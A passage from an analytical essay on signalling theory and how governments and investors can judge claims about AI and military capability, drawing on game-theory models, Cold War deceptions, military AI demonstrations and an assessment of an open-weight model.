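Trager built this model to explain threats, and it doesn't automatically apply to claims of strength. Suppose that when A claims to be strong, B either concedes a 0.7 share or arms and goes to war, and that arming does the same damage as in the earlier example of feigned weakness. A weak A gets 0.4 if it keeps quiet and 0.25 in a war with an armed B, so it does better by boasting if B concedes more than one time in three. A strong A gets 0.6 by keeping quiet and fighting an unprepared B, but only 0.35 against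 an armed one, so it does better by boasting only if B concedes more than about seven times in ten. The risk that B will arm therefore deters a strong A more than a weak one, which is the opposite of what B needs in order to trust the claim.

The boast would inform B if the likely reaction hurt weak senders more than strong ones. For example, boasting may provoke tighter export controls, which would hurt a country that relies on imported chips more than one that makes its own advanced chips.

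### Admissions against interest

An admission against interest is a statement that harms the speaker if others believe it. A laboratory seeking investment gains nothing by saying that its model lags behind its rivals'. Suppose 20% of lagging laboratories admit that they lag, and 1% of leading laboratories falsely say that they do. The admission then has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of a lag. If all the other laboratories claim to lead, that claim has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.24 in favour of a lead. Wolitzky makes a similar point about Crawford and Sobel's model, where a sender biased upwards can naturally "confess" to having the lowest possible value, because no sender with a higher value would want to be mistaken for one with the lowest.

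To judge how much weight an admission deserves, a listener has to know whether it helps or hurts the speaker. A government that wants another country to lift its export controls may gain by admitting a chip shortage, because the shortage shows how much business the other country's chipmakers are losing. But the admission also encourages those who want to keep the controls, because it suggests that they work. An observer who can't tell which effect the government expects to matter more should give its statement little weight. Similarly, an investor who hears a laboratory complain of too few chips should consider the reason it gives. The laboratory is admitting a weakness if it says it can't train a competitive model, but boasting if it says it has more customers than it can serve.

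A state can have opposite motives in different settings, sometimes at the same time. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, distinguishes bargaining, in which a state exaggerates how far its goals conflict with its rival's to win concessions, from reassurance, in which it plays down the conflict to avoid provoking opposition. The United States and China may be bargaining over Taiwan while each is trying to work out the other's aims for the world economy. Yoder writes about goals, but claims about strength raise the same difficulty, because a government may advertise its military AI in a territorial dispute and stress its industry's backwardness in trade talks.

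How informative a statement is also depends on the speaker's loyalties. Trager's review describes the political scientist Andrew Kydd's finding that a mediator biased towards one side can convince that side that its opponent is determined to fight. A mediator who only wants peace can't, because they would say so whether or not it was true. Similarly, a supporter of export controls who concedes that Chinese laboratories are catching up despite the controls deserves more attention than a chip exporter who says the same.

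A sender can admit a weakness in order to be believed about other things. Trager's review reports that diplomats can persuade each other of their resolve on some issues by admitting that they lack it on others. A developer could likewise concede that its model is poor at something few customers want, to make its praise of the rest more believable. Admissions are also often partial. If DeepSeek's main interest was sales, it was sensible to read its statement that V4 Pro trailed by three to six months as meaning that the lag was at least three months.

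Silence is not an admission if everyone has a reason to keep quiet. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing and will earn more if Rayco hires her before she reveals it. She keeps quiet whichever task it is, so Rayco can't infer the answer from her silence. The same applies to a developer that withholds its model's size because rivals could use the figure.

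### Several audiences

A public claim can be more honest than a private one when the sender wants to mislead its audiences in different directions. Suppose a developer wants investors to overestimate its model by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and regulators to underestimate it by 0.1, and cares equally about both. By Crawford and Sobel's result, it can credibly tell investors in private only whether the model is above or below 0.3, and regulators only whether it is above or below 0.7. If it has to make one statement to both, the biases cancel. The estimate it most wants them to share is then the true one, so it can credibly give the exact figure.

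Wolitzky notes that public talk may also convey nothing to anyone if one listener's interests are far from the sender's, even when private talk could have informed the others. Suppose the developer wants a foreign government to overestimate its model by 0.1 but investors to overestimate it by 0.6. In private, the government could learn whether the model is above or below 0.3. In public, the developer's average bias is 0.35, which is above the limit of 0.25, so the government learns nothing.

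These calculations assume that the developer has all its listeners in mind. But a company often gives no thought to the foreign officials who will read its presentation to investors. The officials should then discount the claim because the company wants to raise money, as a careful investor would, and not treat it as a message meant for them.

Even a heavily discounted claim can change what a rival does. In the example of feigned weakness, B armed once it put the chance that A was strong above one in four. A company's sales pitch with a likelihood ratio of only 1.7 would raise B's estimate from 20 per cent to about 30 per cent, enough for B to start building up its forces. The company would have raised its money, but its government would then face a rival that is arming.

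Officials can also watch how the intended audience responds. Trager's review notes that a state can infer whether a great power has privately promised to support an ally from how boldly the ally bargains in public. Investors who have tried an unreleased model in private know more about it than a foreign ministry does. If they then invest large sums, that is better evidence than the presentation, though they may be betting on the company's next model.

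## What makes a signal hard to fake

A sender that wants to convince a rival that it is strong needs more than words if a weak sender would say the same. It can send a costly signal, make a claim that carries a penalty for lying, or offer evidence the rival can check. A costly signal stops being informative once weak senders can easily copy it, a penalty deters nobody if lies go undetected, and evidence is useless to a rival who can't test it.

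### Actions that cost the weak more

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) contains the best-known model of a signal that is too expensive to copy. An employer can't see how able applicants are before hiring them. Less able people produce 1 and more able people produce 2. Applicants can buy education, which in this model doesn't improve their work. In money and effort, y units of education cost a less able person y and a more able person half of y.

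Suppose an employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching the threshold raises an applicant's pay by 1. Suppose also that each unit of education takes effort equivalent to 1 in pay for a less able applicant and half that for an able one. A less able applicant then won't find it worthwhile to reach a threshold above 1, but an able applicant will as long as it is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and the employer can infer ability from education.

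The sorting can leave everyone worse off. If a third of applicants are less able and nobody buys education, the employer pays everybody the average, about 1.67. With an education threshold just above 1, the less able earn 1, and the able earn 2 but spend at least 0.5 on education, leaving at most 1.5. An able applicant who skipped education would earn only 1, because the employer would take them for one of the less able.

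Spence's critical assumption is that a signal costs less to those who have more of the quality it is meant to show. He noted that this can hold for one kind of ability and fail for another, so a diploma may be useful to one employer but not to another who needs a different ability. Likewise, a developer's polished programming tools might be good evidence that its model can code, but no evidence about its ability in biology.

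A signal must meet a stricter test in the bargaining example than in Spence's job market, where both groups gain the same amount by being taken for able. Strong A gains only 0.1 if B believes it is strong, while weak A gains 0.3. A signal separates them only if it costs strong A at most 0.1 and weak A at least 0.3, so it must cost weak A at least three times what it costs strong A. Education in Spence's model would fail this test because it costs the less able group only twice as much, and enough of it to put off weak A would cost strong A 0.15. If a signal cost weak A five times what it cost strong A, any amount that cost weak A between 0.3 and 0.5 would work.

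Burning money costs strong A and weak A the same, so it fails in the same way as the flat fee that Fearon considered. If B required A to burn 0.2 to be believed, only weak A would find it worth paying. Burning money works better as evidence of how much someone wants a thing. A buyer who badly wants a house will put down a nonrefundable deposit that a casual buyer won't. But weak A gains more than strong A from being believed strong, so a method that can reveal resolve may reveal nothing about capability.

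A refund guarantee on an AI model could meet the three-to-one condition. Suppose a developer promises $100 to any customer whose task its model fails. If a strong model fails 2 tasks in 100 and a weak one fails 20, the promise costs the strong model's developer an average of $2 a task and the weak model's developer $20. The guarantee would be no evidence about tasks it doesn't cover, and the developer of a weak model, with enough money, might still decide that the reputation was worth the refunds.

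Spence's employer also has an advantage that governments lack. After hiring people, it finds out what they can do, and it changes its pay scale if diplomas no longer distinguish more able workers from less able ones. A government that overrates a rival's action as a signal may not discover the mistake for years, or until a war.

### Claims that are costly if false

Unlike education, a penalty for lying places no burden on honest senders unless they are punished by mistake. In the bargaining example, it only has to deter weak A, which gains 0.3 from a successful bluff. But if lies are discovered only one time in four, the penalty must be at least 1.2, which is more than the whole prize. Strong A would then stop making true claims if it expected B to punish it wrongly more than about one time in twelve.

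Most real penalties are neither zero nor large enough to stop all lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) analyses the cases in between. It adds a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's model of a biased sender, on the same scale from 0 to 1. The cost can come from the chance of an audit, the trouble of falsifying records, or a plain dislike of lying. In the paper's main example, the cost is k times the square of the exaggeration, where k measures how heavily the sender weighs lying against getting the estimate it wants.

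Almost every sender in this model exaggerates, and the receiver knows it. Suppose a sender has a k of 1 and wants the receiver's estimate to be 0.1 too high. If its true value is 0.5, it claims 0.6, and the receiver marks the claim down to 0.5. The sender bears the penalty for lying without misleading the receiver. It can't tell the truth instead, because the receiver would mark down an honest 0.5 to about 0.4.

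The marking down stops working near the top of the scale. Nobody can claim more than 1, so the strongest senders run out of room to exaggerate and all make the same claim. Kartik's formulas give these figures for a sender that wants an estimate 0.1 too high:

| Weight on lying, k | Claim by a sender whose true value is 0.5 | Senders who all claim the maximum | Receiver's average squared error, compared with hearing nothing |
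|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.85 | those above 0.62 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.60 | those above 0.86 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 0.53 | those above 0.96 | under 0.01% |

Cheap talk with the same bias left the receiver with 37% of its error, so even a light penalty helps a good deal. A light penalty helps least at the top of the range, where AI claims tend to cluster. If every leading developer describes its model as the best in the world, the claim may still separate them from weaker developers, but it won't rank them.

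The receiver can discount a claim accurately only if it knows how much the sender wants to exaggerate and how much lying costs the sender. Suppose a foreign ministry hears the claim of 0.6 and wrongly believes that k is 0.25, perhaps because it thinks the sender's courts are weak. It will put the true value at about 0.29 when it is really 0.5. A credulous listener makes the opposite mistake and accepts 0.6. Kartik shows that having some credulous listeners affects the sender much as a lying cost does, because the sender doesn't want to push their estimate too far above the one it prefers.

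Companies risk more by lying than governments do, because investors can sue them. Few courts can punish a foreign ministry, so it risks mainly its reputation.

### Evidence the weak could not produce

A sender who can't lie can still withhold information. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He may report or withhold each one but can't misreport it, because the customer can try the product or because the law forbids false advertising. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, made essentially the same argument. Both concluded that the salesman will disclose everything.

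Suppose ten laboratories have models whose true quality runs from 1 to 10, and each can prove its own score for free. If all stay silent, a receiver will guess 5.5 for each. The laboratories with 6 or more then gain by proving their scores. The receiver now guesses 3 for the silent ones, so those with 4 and 5 prove theirs, which lowers the guess to 2. The laboratory with 3 then proves its score, followed by the one with 2, so everyone knows that the last silent laboratory has 1. In the same way, if strong A could prove its strength for free, B could safely take silence for weakness and offer 0.4.

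*Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that the argument only works if truthful evidence costs nothing to show. Proof of AI capability is seldom free. Suppose it costs each of the ten laboratories the equivalent of 2 points. Those with 6 or more still provide it. The laboratory with 5 gains nothing by doing so, because proof would raise the receiver's guess from 3 to 5 but also cost 2. Half the laboratories therefore stay silent, and the receiver can't tell a 5 from a 1.

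For a government, the larger loss often comes from what the proof reveals. If strong A's proof helped B prepare as much as arming did in the example of feigned weakness, the midpoint deal would fall from 0.7 to 0.45. Strong A would do better to keep quiet and fight an unprepared B, which is worth 0.6.

Silence is also ambiguous when the receiver doesn't know whether proof exists. Milgrom's buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know", an assumption he called extreme. Suppose proof is free again, but only half of all laboratories have run the test, and whether a laboratory has done so is unrelated to its quality. The receiver can't distinguish a laboratory that hides a bad score from one that never ran the test. By the same reasoning as before, laboratories that scored 5 or more reveal their scores and those that scored 4 or less don't. The receiver guesses about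 4.6 for every silent laboratory, which is higher than any of the hidden scores.

Developers can choose which results to show even when every result they show is genuine. In another of Milgrom's models, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, so the salesman presents the most favourable. The buyer should then assume that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown, which is sound as long as the buyer knows how many items there were in total. Suppose a model's scores on different tests are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A developer that runs three tests and publishes all of them will show an average of about 50, but one that runs thirty and publishes the best three will show about 94. A receiver who sees three excellent scores therefore needs to know how many tests the developer ran.

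### Who pays, and when

Political scientists classify signals of resolve by how the sender incurs the cost. Fearon distinguished sinking costs, which a state bears whatever happens next, from tying hands, which costs it something only if it backs down. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more types, since a sender can bear the cost now or later, and the cost may or may not depend on whether it keeps its word.

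Installment costs fall due later whatever the sender does. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory, construction is a sunk cost, but guarding and maintaining the weapons costs money every year. Quek puts the upkeep of one such base at about $260 million a year. Reducible costs are costs that the sender pays now and recovers, at least in part, by following through. Someone who packs their bags before threatening to move out has already done some of the work of leaving. President Kennedy similarly evacuated the families of American servicemen from the Guantanamo base in Cuba in October 1962. The evacuation didn't improve his chances of winning a war, but it reduced what he would lose in one. Shortly before Khrushchev wrote to propose a settlement, Soviet intelligence told him that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. He had also learned that American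 forces were on high alert, so it's unclear how much the hospital orders influenced his decision.

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults, recruited online in December 2017. All read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a piece of territory. Each person then read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

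| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Rating at cost 0 | Rating at cost 2 | Rating at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Reducible costs | Now, but recovers the cost if it keeps its word | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |

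Threats with small costs were no more convincing than threats with none, except when the sender could recover the costs. Quek suggests that a half-hearted signal may look like a lack of resolve. High costs made threats more convincing, though for installment costs the gain over a costless threat was small enough to be due to chance. Cheap talk was also more convincing than theory predicts, as 54% of those who read about a sunk cost of zero found the threat credible.

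The comparison between mechanisms is weaker evidence than the comparison between cost levels. At a cost of zero all four threats are the same, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording evidently affected the ratings. That spread is larger than the effect of raising the cost from 0 to 10 for every mechanism except reducible costs. Participants also learned the exact cost from a neutral narrator, a source no intelligence service has. In Quek's earlier games, where players chose whether to send such signals, determined players sank costs more often, so the signal was informative, but the other side gave way equally often with or without it.

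### Which of these work for capability

CSET applied the same four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), the brief whose definition of costly signals fits promises better than claims of capability. Its examples have the same slant:

- **Tying hands:** national policy statements, votes in international bodies, and public commitments to test models.
- **Sunk costs:** licensing and registration rules for algorithms, and large investments in testing facilities.
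- **Installment costs:** continuing verification of AI systems, and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres.
- **Reducible costs:** investment in models whose workings people can interpret, alternative design principles for AI-enabled systems, and commitments to help develop standards for AI investment.

Its case studies cover military AI, American support for "democratic AI" that respects rights and privacy, and companies' release of language models. Most of this is evidence about what a government or company intends to do. A vote for a resolution on military AI is evidence of a state's aims, or at least of which states it wants to be associated with, and a state with poor AI can cast it as easily as one with excellent AI. The same goes for policy statements, design principles and work on standards. A promise to test a model is mainly evidence of caution until someone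 publishes the results.

A few of the examples do apply to capability. Chip accounting could show a rival how much computing power a country is devoting to AI, which limits what it can train and run. A register of models could record their size and the computing power used to train them, and a fine for false entries would add a cost to lying. Testing facilities can produce checkable evidence if outsiders choose the tests or watch them. In each case the receiver learns about capability from the records and results. How much the sender spent hardly matters, since a weak country can build an expensive testing centre too.

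Quek's reducible costs come closest to a signal of capability that works through cost alone. Suppose A spends 0.35 on equipment that earns money back only if A's AI is good. Strong A gets back 0.3 and weak A gets nothing, so their net costs are 0.05 and 0.35, and only strong A finds the spending worthwhile. This works only if the return depends on the AI itself. If customers or allies pay because the spending impressed them, weak A recovers its money too.

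CSET also warns that companies may see the costs of a signal differently from governments, and that officials may misread signals if they don't know enough about the technology to judge how significant a capability is. Both warnings matter more for claims of strength. An official who doesn't know what resources an expert team needs for a task can't tell whether a weaker team could have done it.

### When AI makes imitation cheaper

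A signal can become easier to fake when the gap in effort between strong and weak senders shrinks, and AI tools are one cause. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models applicants who can write their own cover letters or pay for AI help, while the employer sees only the letter. The tools help everyone in the model, but they save weaker applicants more effort, which narrows the gap that made a good letter informative.

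His logic is easy to follow with Spence's numbers. Without AI, a unit of written work costs a less able applicant 1 and an able one 0.5, so able applicants must produce 1 unit to stand out, at a cost of 0.5. Now suppose that with AI, fees included, a unit costs the less able 0.25 and the able 0.2. Less able applicants will then produce up to 4 units to imitate able ones, so able applicants must produce 4 units to stand out. Their total cost rises from 0.5 to 0.8, even though each unit costs them less than half as much as before.

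In the bargaining example, producing more of the signal would not work. A signal that cost weak A five times as much as it cost strong A could distinguish them. But if AI lowers that ratio to 1.25, sending enough of the signal to deter weak A would cost strong A at least 0.24. Strong A gains only 0.1 from being believed, so it would stop signalling.

Vaccari finds that the way a tool is priced can lead weaker and stronger applicants to submit the same letter. If the tool carries a membership fee but little or no charge for use, weaker applicants may subscribe while stronger ones still write by hand. Up to a point, a weaker applicant with the tool can improve the letter more easily than a stronger applicant without it, so a slightly better letter is no evidence of ability. The stronger applicant would need a large improvement to stand out and may not think it worth the effort.

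Employers can turn to evidence that AI is less able to supply, such as a supervised work trial. In the model, able applicants use this first and add written work only if the employer can't supervise them for long enough. With enough supervision, the employer can always tell able applicants from weaker ones. A smaller increase in supervision can leave the employer knowing less than before, because the seller of the AI tool may respond by changing its prices and targeting weaker applicants. Vaccari cites two studies from 2025 that found written applications becoming less informative, and in one of them employers gave more weight to work histories. The rest is theory about job applicants. The pricing result may not apply to governments judging each other's AI capability, because no seller of AI tools sets its prices based on what one government can learn about another.

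The change in who can imitate whom does apply to AI developers. A laboratory with a mediocre model could use a rival's stronger one to write its software, polish its technical report or prepare its demonstration. Good work would then be weaker evidence about the laboratory, because the receiver could not be sure whose model did it. The nearest equivalent of the supervised trial is a task that the receiver chooses and watches the laboratory's own model perform.

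## Weapon tests, parades and use in war

A nuclear test comes closer to proving a capability than almost any other action. The explosion shakes the ground and, unless the rock contains it fully, releases radioactive material into the air. Instruments in other countries can detect both. A state without a working device can't produce that material, however much it spends. Other countries can also learn of a test without an announcement. In September 1949 an American weather plane collected radioactive debris over the North Pacific, and President Truman made the first Soviet atomic test public before Moscow had mentioned it. The evidence had to overcome doubt, since American experts had expected a Soviet bomb nearly three years later, according to the CIA's (1992) history of the U-2 spy plane.

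Ground shaking alone would not prove that a test was nuclear, because a large pile of ordinary explosives can produce similar shaking. In 1985 the United States set off nearly 5,000 tons of them in New Mexico to simulate a small nuclear blast. North Korea's first test, in October 2006, exploded with a force of less than a kiloton, and American intelligence confirmed that it was nuclear only after finding radioactive debris in air samples.

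A test does not show how many weapons a state has. *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957), a top-secret CIA estimate, examined how far the Soviet Union could be hoaxing its rivals. It found no serious possibility that Soviet nuclear explosions were a hoax, but conceded that its figure for the Soviet stockpile could be badly wrong. An earlier figure had been badly wrong. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, a CIA memorandum credited the Soviet Union with 25 bombs. The historian Raymond Garthoff notes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the CIA's own retrospective on such errors, that the country had no stockpile of ready weapons that year.

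One successful test is also weak evidence of reliability. A design that always works is only twice as likely to pass a single test as one that works half the time, but it is 32 times as likely to pass five in a row. An explosion does not show that a state can deliver the weapon, either. The hydrogen device that the United States tested in 1952 weighed about 80 tons, and no aircraft could have carried it.

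### The bomber gap

To threaten American cities, the Soviet Union needed long-range bombers as well as bombs. In 1953 an American attaché saw a new one, which NATO called the Bison, at an airfield near Moscow. In the spring and summer of 1955 observers reported more than 30. According to the CIA history, they had seen the same 10 aircraft fly past an air show, circle out of sight and return. Other accounts differ. Mihalka (1982), in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981*, reports that 29 planes passed in three flights when the Soviet Union had about ten operational bombers. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog, describes ten bombers of two types passing six times.

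The sightings fed alarm in Washington about a "bomber gap". Early in 1956 the Air Force chief of staff told senators that the Soviet Union already had more Bisons than the United States had B-52s. That summer the first U-2 flights photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. According to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, this allowed the White House to refuse the Air Force extra B-52s. But the CIA couldn't tell Congress about the photographs that had convinced the president. When it lowered its figures for Soviet bomber production in November 1956, some members of Congress suspected that the White House had ordered the change to save money.

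The air show exaggerated the number of Bisons about threefold, but American forecasts were much further off. Garthoff reports that the estimates of 1955 to 1957 projected 700 to 800 heavy bombers, and that the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 used as tankers. The 1957 estimate projected 800 by mid-1960, on the reasoning that the Soviet Union needed a force that could strike America, would have to rely on aircraft for some years, and would therefore build them. By its own account, the forecast rested more on "deduction and argument" than on tangible evidence, and Army intelligence dissented.

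Mihalka sees the display as part of a Soviet habit of exaggerating when weak and claiming only parity when strong. He adds that Americans who preferred to think they had fooled themselves made the deception easier, but concedes that little evidence ties Soviet weapons deployments directly to a programme of deception. According to the 1957 estimate, the Soviet Union was probably no longer trying to inflate the count, since it had neglected easy ways of doing so. The CIA's *1957 Soviet May Day Air Demonstration* (1957) counted only 10 Bisons and 9 Bears, the other main type of long-range bomber, in that year's flypast, although observers had seen more of both a year earlier. Verrier's *Overestimating Soviet Airpower* traces American overestimates to the early 1940s, before the air show. The trick at the show was real, but it worked on people who already expected a large bomber force, and their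 expectations contributed more to the overestimate than the trick did.

The method used in the 1957 estimate can be applied to any military display. The analysts started with evidence that nobody could have faked. On 26 April 1956 competent observers had seen 22 Bisons and 12 Bears in the air at the same moment, so the Soviet Union had at least that many, even if some planes had circled and flown past more than once. The analysts then assumed that all the other evidence was false, and asked whether faking it would have cost the Soviet Union more than it could gain. They decided that faking the evidence for the Soviet air-warning network would have been at least as hard as building the network. They couldn't rule out on cost alone that the anti-aircraft missile sites around Moscow were a hoax, but thought it highly unlikely, partly because the construction work went far beyond what a hoax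 required.

### The Homing Overlay Experiment

The United States planned a deception of its own in the 1980s. In the Homing Overlay Experiment, the Army tried four times in 1983 and 1984 to destroy an incoming missile by hitting it with an interceptor that carried no explosive. The first three attempts failed. *The first 'hit-to-kill' kinetic energy interceptor missile*, by the SMDC/ARSTRAT Historical Office, describes the fourth as the first successful intercept of its kind.

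In August 1993 the *New York Times* reported that the fourth test had been a sham. According to the summary in the *Los Angeles Times*, *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*, scientists on the project said the organisers had rigged the test to secure money from Congress, and former officials said Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had approved a programme of deception. One military officer said nobody had designed the programme to deceive Congress.

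Congress asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government on its behalf, to investigate. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed that a deception plan had existed. For the first two tests, the Defense Department had prepared to make near misses look like hits, to influence Soviet views of American missile defence. It dropped the plan before the third test and never told Congress about it. GAO found that the plan had not affected the results of the first two tests and that the fourth test was genuine. The interceptor steered by its own infrared sensor, not by a beacon on the target, and the collision destroyed the target without an explosive charge.

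The inquiry also found that the Army had made the target easier for the infrared sensor to see, and that the Defense Department had not reported this to Congress. GAO considered the change reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would work. But the hit showed only that an interceptor could find and strike a target made easier to detect, and a defence against real warheads would need to do more.

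If the interceptor in an early test had passed close to its target and the plan to fake a hit had worked, distant Soviet observers would have seen the same thing as after a real collision. A nuclear explosion shows a rival the capability itself, but an interceptor test shows only a target breaking up, which a weaker sender can arrange by other means. The sender holds the records that could show whether the interceptor hit.

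An honest test can still make a weapon look better than it is if the testers know what is coming. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group, says that the system defending the United States against long-range missiles receives "reference data" before a test. These are predictions of how the targets will appear in flight, and the software looks for objects that match. A real attacker would have strong reason to disguise its warheads.

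### Deciding whether to reveal a weapon

A state may prefer to hide its strength, as China did in Korea. A state that reveals a secret capability may gain political influence, but may also lose effectiveness in war because the rival develops countermeasures. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long (2020) study this choice in peacetime and argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the rival can counter it.

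In the bargaining example, suppose that strong A's whole advantage comes from one secret weapon. If A hides it, B offers a 0.4 share, and A does better by fighting, which is worth 0.6. If A shows it, B believes A is strong and A gets 0.7, unless B finds a countermeasure before they reach a deal. In that case A is no better off than weak A and gets 0.4. A therefore does better by showing the weapon only if the chance of a countermeasure is below one in three. If A also has a second weapon that would preserve half of its advantage, a countermeasure to the first would leave it with 0.55, and A does better by showing the first if the chance of a countermeasure is below two in three.

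Green and Long's main case is American anti-submarine warfare in the Cold War. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020), a review by a naval strategist, describes the background. Early Soviet submarines carried short-range missiles and had to approach the American coast to threaten it. As Soviet missiles improved and Western forces got better at hunting submarines, Soviet commanders kept the boats closer to home, where Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them.

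Holmes agrees that revealing a capability can be worthwhile but objects that a state rarely has to choose between revealing everything and revealing nothing. A navy can let rivals know that it can hit ships from a great distance while hiding how the missile finds them. He also points out that secrecy can weaken a military, because crews who can't practise with a weapon in realistic conditions may use it badly, and the weapon may not work at all. Appearance may also affect a rival's impression. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships, with missiles and antennas crowded on deck, seemed more formidable than American ships that were better but kept their missiles below. In *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), David Allison and Stephen Herzog added that revealing a capability risks spreading the technology. A state weighing one rival's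 countermeasures may forget that other countries are watching too.

In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu use formal models and historical cases to examine when states reveal secret weapons during a crisis. According to them, a state may show a weapon instead of taking military action, to reduce the danger in a contest of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. The motive affects what a receiver can infer. If a state unveils a weapon while it is losing, the weapon may be real, but its appearance is also evidence that the state's other forces are in trouble. A state that hopes to avoid fighting may show a weapon before it is ready to use it.

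### What outsiders can see of military AI

An AI weapon's effectiveness depends largely on its software, but an observer usually sees only the machine. On 2 May 2024 the US Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, flew in the front seat of the X-62A, an F-16 fighter modified so that AI could fly it. The X-62A fought a mock battle against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Kendall told reporters afterwards that he had seen enough to trust such software to decide whether to launch weapons.

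Taking a senior official along was a costly signal of safety, since an air force whose software often lost control of the aircraft would have risked killing him. A safety pilot on board could take over, however, which reduced the risk and weakened the signal. The flight gave much less evidence of fighting ability. An F-16 can turn sharply whoever flies it, so watching it turn teaches an observer little about the AI. Engineers could also have scripted the manoeuvres in advance, and from the ground a script might look much like skilful improvisation. A rival would learn more by comparing the software with human pilots in the same type of aircraft, from starting positions the rival chose. It would also want to know how often the safety pilot intervened over many flights, and how the software coped with an opponent whose aircraft and tactics its developers had never seen.

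Parades offer weaker evidence of capability. At a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025 marking the end of the Second World War, trucks carried uncrewed jets and large uncrewed submarines past the crowd. As the 1957 estimate rightly pointed out, a photograph taken by a trustworthy person is genuine, but the object in it may be a dummy. Mihalka quotes a former head of the Czechoslovak disinformation section, who recalled that in the 1960s his country's general staff had built fake missile ramps and staged false troop transfers to mislead NATO. The vehicles in Beijing may all have worked, but an uncrewed jet that can choose its own route looks the same on a truck as one that needs an operator for every turn. The parade was better evidence of what China wanted to build than of how well its software worked.

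War tests weapons against an enemy who is trying to defeat them. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, and developers have responded with software that can lock on to a target and finish the attack after the link fails. Software that kept working for months against such jamming would have passed a harder test than any on a range. But outsiders mostly see short videos selected by the units that release them, and a video may not show whether software or a skilled operator steered the drone in the last few seconds.

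Governments close to the fighting see more of what military AI can do. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars serve as testing grounds for military AI, and that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange what they learn. Their evidence on Mexican drug cartels is a reason not to credit AI too quickly. Cartel drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, but Kempkey and colleagues conclude that such groups have so far gained human skill from war zones, not knowledge of AI.

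The war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 led to a much larger claim about AI. Newsweek (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported that Maven, a targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That figure is good evidence of the speed of the whole American operation, but it doesn't separate Maven's contribution from that of aircraft, missiles, crews and any target lists that planners had drawn up before the war. To measure Maven's part, a rival would need to know how many targets it proposed, how many of them staff rejected, and how long the same staff would have taken without it.

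The quality of the targeting is in dispute. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek cited press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had released no findings by late November. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

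## Open-weight releases

An open-weight release lets a rival download an AI model's weights (its parameters) and examine the model itself, whereas foreign observers had to judge Soviet bombers from the ground.

### How outsiders test a published model

The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026 and said the model's programming ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two recent Anthropic models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published three weeks later, describes how American testers checked this claim. They downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on servers that CAISI controlled, using the settings Z.ai recommended. They repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores and got the same results. This ruled out a bad setup, which would have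 lowered the model's scores on the other tests.

GLM-5.2 scored 42% on a test that CAISI wrote and kept private, in which a model rewrites software tools in a different programming language. Opus 4.8 scored 61%, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6.

Releasing a model's weights prevents some ways of cheating on tests. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could answer a tester's questions with a better model than the one it advertises, swap models between tests, or save the questions and train on them. If testers download the weights and run the model themselves, the model stays the same and the developer never sees the questions. Luck is also unlikely to raise a score much when the tasks are a large random sample. A model that can solve 30% of a large pool of tasks would solve 40% or more of a random 300 less than once in a thousand tries,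 and a tester who doubts the result can draw another 300.

An open-weight release is convincing because a developer without a good model can't publish one, unless it has copied somebody else's. What the release costs the developer adds little. Suppose a strong model would earn its owner 100 and a weak one 10 if customers could get it only from the owner, and publishing the weights halves those earnings. The release then costs the strong developer 50 and the weak one 5, which is the reverse of Spence's signals, which work because they cost the weak more. If receivers looked only at the sacrifice, a developer with a poor model could easily afford to convince them.

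### What a release leaves open

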